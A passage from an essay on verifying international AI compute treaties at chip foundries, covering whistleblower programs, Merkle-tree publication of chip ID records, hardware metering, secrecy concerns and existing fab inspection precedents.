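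*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how data centers use their chips. Mauricio Baker, by then at RAND, is also its lead author. By Koopmanschap and Barten's tally, the report includes chip production tracking but not fab inspections. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence, three of its six layers of verification, depend on people instead of technology and would work at a fab as well as at a data center.

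Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices the cheater needs and how loyal they are. At a fab, the number of accomplices depends on the method. Running an undeclared production line would involve hundreds of operators and engineers, while deleting a few lots from a database might take two or three people.

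Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and three people who reported misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Similar rewards would attract TSMC employees if the cheater were a company, but fear could easily outweigh the money if it were their own government. For such cases, Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews, so that staff can meet an inspector without seeking one out.

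*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also recommends monitoring key materials, registering the supply of chips and documenting each change of custody. Most of its list comes from Scher and Thiergart, so the large overlap between the proposals isn't independent confirmation that the measures would work.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the records

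The sensors and inspections would protect future counts. For dies that TSMC has already made, the records are the only evidence of how many there were, and someone could change them. Cankaya argues that if employees can steal process secrets, one working for smugglers or a foreign state might be able to delete chip records from a database. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of the 2 nm process. Investigators found that they had taken more than 1,000 photos of TSMC's screens.

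He wants TSMC to publish a fingerprint of its list of electronic chip IDs. The fingerprint would be made with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, while changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second input that produces the same hash.

A list of four dies, A, B, C and D, is enough to show the steps. TSMC first calculates a hash of each die's ID:

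h(A), h(B), h(C), h(D)

It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

h(AB) = hash of h(A) and h(B)
h(CD) = hash of h(C) and h(D)

Finally, it hashes the two results together:

root = hash of h(AB) and h(CD)

This structure is called a hash tree or Merkle tree. TSMC would publish only the root, with a date, and keep the IDs private. Whenever it added a batch of dies, it would publish a new root without disclosing the size of the batch.

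Suppose an inspector later finds die C in a data center and wants to know whether it was on the original list. TSMC supplies h(D) and h(AB). The inspector reads C's ID from the chip, hashes it, combines the result with h(D) to get h(CD), and combines that with h(AB) to get a root. If this root matches the published one, C was on the list on the day of publication. The inspector doesn't need to see the other three IDs.

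Proofs stay short even for long lists, because each added level of the tree doubles the number of dies it can hold. A list of 20 million dies needs 25 levels, so TSMC would have to supply 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, to prove that a particular die was on the list.

Under this proposal, an inspector who received h(D) could guess D's ID and test the guess, because many chip IDs are predictable. TSMC can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each ID before hashing it, and revealing that number only for the die in question.

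If anyone deleted or edited an entry after publication, the list would no longer produce the published root. But the root couldn't show what the missing entry was, so TSMC would need backup copies. It would also have to let a trusted person compare the whole list with the root from time to time, or a deletion could go unnoticed for years.

The root also can't show that the first list was complete. If TSMC left 1,000 dies off the list before it calculated the hashes, every later check would succeed. Cankaya calls this "somewhat contrived" in a footnote, because someone would have had to arrange for unregistered chips before governments had much reason to want them, and keep the arrangement secret. This is a fair answer for chips that TSMC made several years ago, but a much weaker one for chips made after a treaty comes into force, when every government with a secret project would want unregistered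 dies.

Cankaya's precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system that uses the same kind of tree to log the certificates with which websites prove their identity. It has logged more than 2.5 billion of them since 2013. Website owners have a strong reason to get their certificates logged, because Chrome requires it. The chip version lacks a similar requirement. A treaty could create one by forbidding declared data centers to run any accelerator that wasn't on TSMC's list, but operators of hidden data centers would ignore the ban.

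The proposal is still worth adopting. It costs almost nothing, and it is more useful the earlier TSMC starts, because a root published before a dispute is more convincing than one published after TSMC has come under political pressure. TSMC could also include the customer's name and the test result in each entry, which would make it harder to rewrite the history of an order like Sophgo's. But the entry would only preserve the name on file, which would have been wrong for Sophgo's dies.

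### Dies that need the designer's key

Chip designers have their own reason to distrust a foundry's count: a foundry that has the masks for a chip could print more wafers than they ordered and sell the extra dies to someone else. Research on preventing this is called hardware metering, a term Farinaz Koushanfar and Gang Qu introduced in 2001.

The simplest form gives each die a unique number that the designer registers. If an unregistered number turns up on the market, the designer knows that somebody made unreported copies. Active metering goes further and makes the die useless until the designer unlocks it. In one version, which researchers published in 2007, it works like this:

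1. The designer adds a large number of extra states to the circuit that controls the chip. In these states, the chip does nothing useful.
2. When a die first receives power, tiny random differences in its transistors put it into one of the extra states. Which one it enters varies from die to die.
3. The foundry reads the state and sends it to the designer.
4. The designer, who alone knows how the extra states connect, works out the inputs that lead from that state to the chip's normal starting point. Those inputs are the key for that die.
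5. The foundry stores the key on the die, which can then start normally.

Each die needs its own key. If the foundry printed 100 extra wafers of Alder's accelerator, the roughly 4,200 good dies on them would stay locked unless Alder supplied the keys. An inspector could compare the number of keys Alder had issued with the foundry's count, and the two figures would come from companies with opposing interests.

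The number of keys is only an upper limit on the number of working dies, because the foundry may need to unlock a die to test it fully. A dishonest foundry could unlock all 60,000 dies, find that 42,000 work, report 40,000 and sell the other 2,000, so someone would still have to check that the dies it reports as defective are scrapped.

Foundries can also attack the lock. They have the complete layout and can buy an unlocked chip once the product is on sale. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker with both could use automated reasoning software to recover the keys of most of the logic locks they tested. Those locks worked somewhat differently from the one described above, and researchers have since proposed stronger ones, but the attacks have also improved. A foundry could instead try to cut the lock out of the design, though it would need new masks for the layers it changed.

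Collusion is the more serious weakness for a treaty. Metering protects the designer from the foundry, so it works only as long as the designer wants an honest count. If Alder and the foundry agreed to hide 4,200 dies, Alder would issue the extra keys and tell no one. A company that both designs and makes a chip could do this without a partner. Intel does both for its own CPUs, and Huawei would do both for any accelerator it made in its own fabs. A government that could give orders to both a designer and a foundry could also have dies hidden this way.

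An international inspectorate could hold the keys instead of the designer. It would have to make sure that every accelerator design contained the lock and that the fab didn't have a second mask set without it. Scher and Thiergart propose something similar for other safeguards built into chips. Inspectors would evaluate the designs, then test a few randomly chosen dies to confirm that the foundry had made what they approved. Wasil and colleagues propose taking some samples midway through production. Both checks require access to what designers most want to keep secret.

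### The problem of secrecy

Secrecy is the strongest objection to nearly all of these measures. BIS warned that a contract could bar the foundry from analyzing a design file, in which case the foundry couldn't let inspectors analyze it either. Governments would have to override such contracts by law or make customers agree to inspection as a condition of getting chips made. BIS already sets a similar condition for authorized designers, who must agree to its reporting requirements.

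Foundries resisted even a milder demand in 2021, when the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for supply data, including the three largest customers for each product and each customer's share of its sales. TSMC left its customers' confidential information out of its response.

Samsung answered too, reportedly also leaving out customer information and asking the department to keep its reply confidential. The department published its findings in January 2022 without naming anyone's customers. The best-known result was that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

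Reporting only totals may therefore answer the secrecy objection. A treaty that capped world production wouldn't require publishing each designer's share. But there are so few large designers that even totals can reveal confidential information. If TSMC announced how many AI dies it made on its 3 nm node each quarter, Nvidia could subtract its own and learn how many its competitors had ordered. The inspectorate could publish the figure a year late, or tell governments only whether production was under the cap.

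A treaty inspector has to be able to trace a total back to individual lots, whereas a survey about a shortage could take companies' answers largely on trust. Sealed records could help inspectors do this. The foundry would commit to its detailed records with a hash tree, keep them on its own premises, and open only the entries that inspectors picked at random. Cankaya suggests that inspectors with security clearance could see the chip IDs if needed. This arrangement would limit how much any one inspector learned, but inspectors would still have to compare the opened entries with real wafers and masks.

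A trusted auditor could do that work and report only the result. Accounting firms already see confidential figures from competing companies, and Scher and Thiergart imagine a small group of experts from each country working under strict information security. But it would be hard to find people whom the American, Chinese and Taiwanese governments and the foundries' customers all trust. An auditor from a neutral country might not know enough about chipmaking, and anyone who did would probably have worked for one of the companies involved.

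Baker points out that governments have given up bigger secrets than these. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But knowing where a missile base is doesn't help anyone build a better missile, whereas an engineer who spent a month inspecting a 2 nm line could learn things that a competitor would pay a great deal for. The thefts at TSMC show that stealing such information takes little equipment. So a foundry would probably find it easier to accept a counter that reports only mask codes and wafer numbers than a resident inspector.

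### What anyone has tried at a fab

Fabs already have much of what these proposals call for. Their machines log every wafer, guards control the exits, and financial auditors check the stock, but all of this serves the company and its customers. No leading-edge foundry has publicly reported letting a foreign government or an international body install its own counters, and TSMC has not announced a published root for its chip IDs.

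Outsiders inspect fabs for narrower purposes. Chips for passports and bank cards often need certification under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Evaluators visit the factories and check, among other things, how they guard wafers and destroy rejected dies. The US Defense Department accredits certain American chip plants as trusted suppliers, partly so it can track its own chips from one step to the next. Fabs in both programs want the certificate and have little reason to hide production, so neither program has been tested against a foundry that is trying to cheat.

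SMIC has accepted a form of American oversight too. In 2007, the United States made it a "validated end-user", which let it import some controlled equipment without applying for a license each time. In return, SMIC had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The program was meant to keep the equipment in civilian use and didn't involve counting dies. Relations have worsened so much since then that the program is weak evidence of what China would accept today, though it does show that the United States could once trade for access to a Chinese fab.

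Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for teams that deliberately try to beat the safeguards, because many of the technologies they discuss have not been built or seriously tested. A foundry could run such a test on a single production line by fitting the counters to the lithography machines, having a few employees try to get an unreported lot past them, and checking whether the inspectors noticed. Baker's nuclear history supports starting on that scale, since all the strongest inspection systems replaced weaker ones. The IAEA's system began with research reactors before it covered every nuclear facility in a country.
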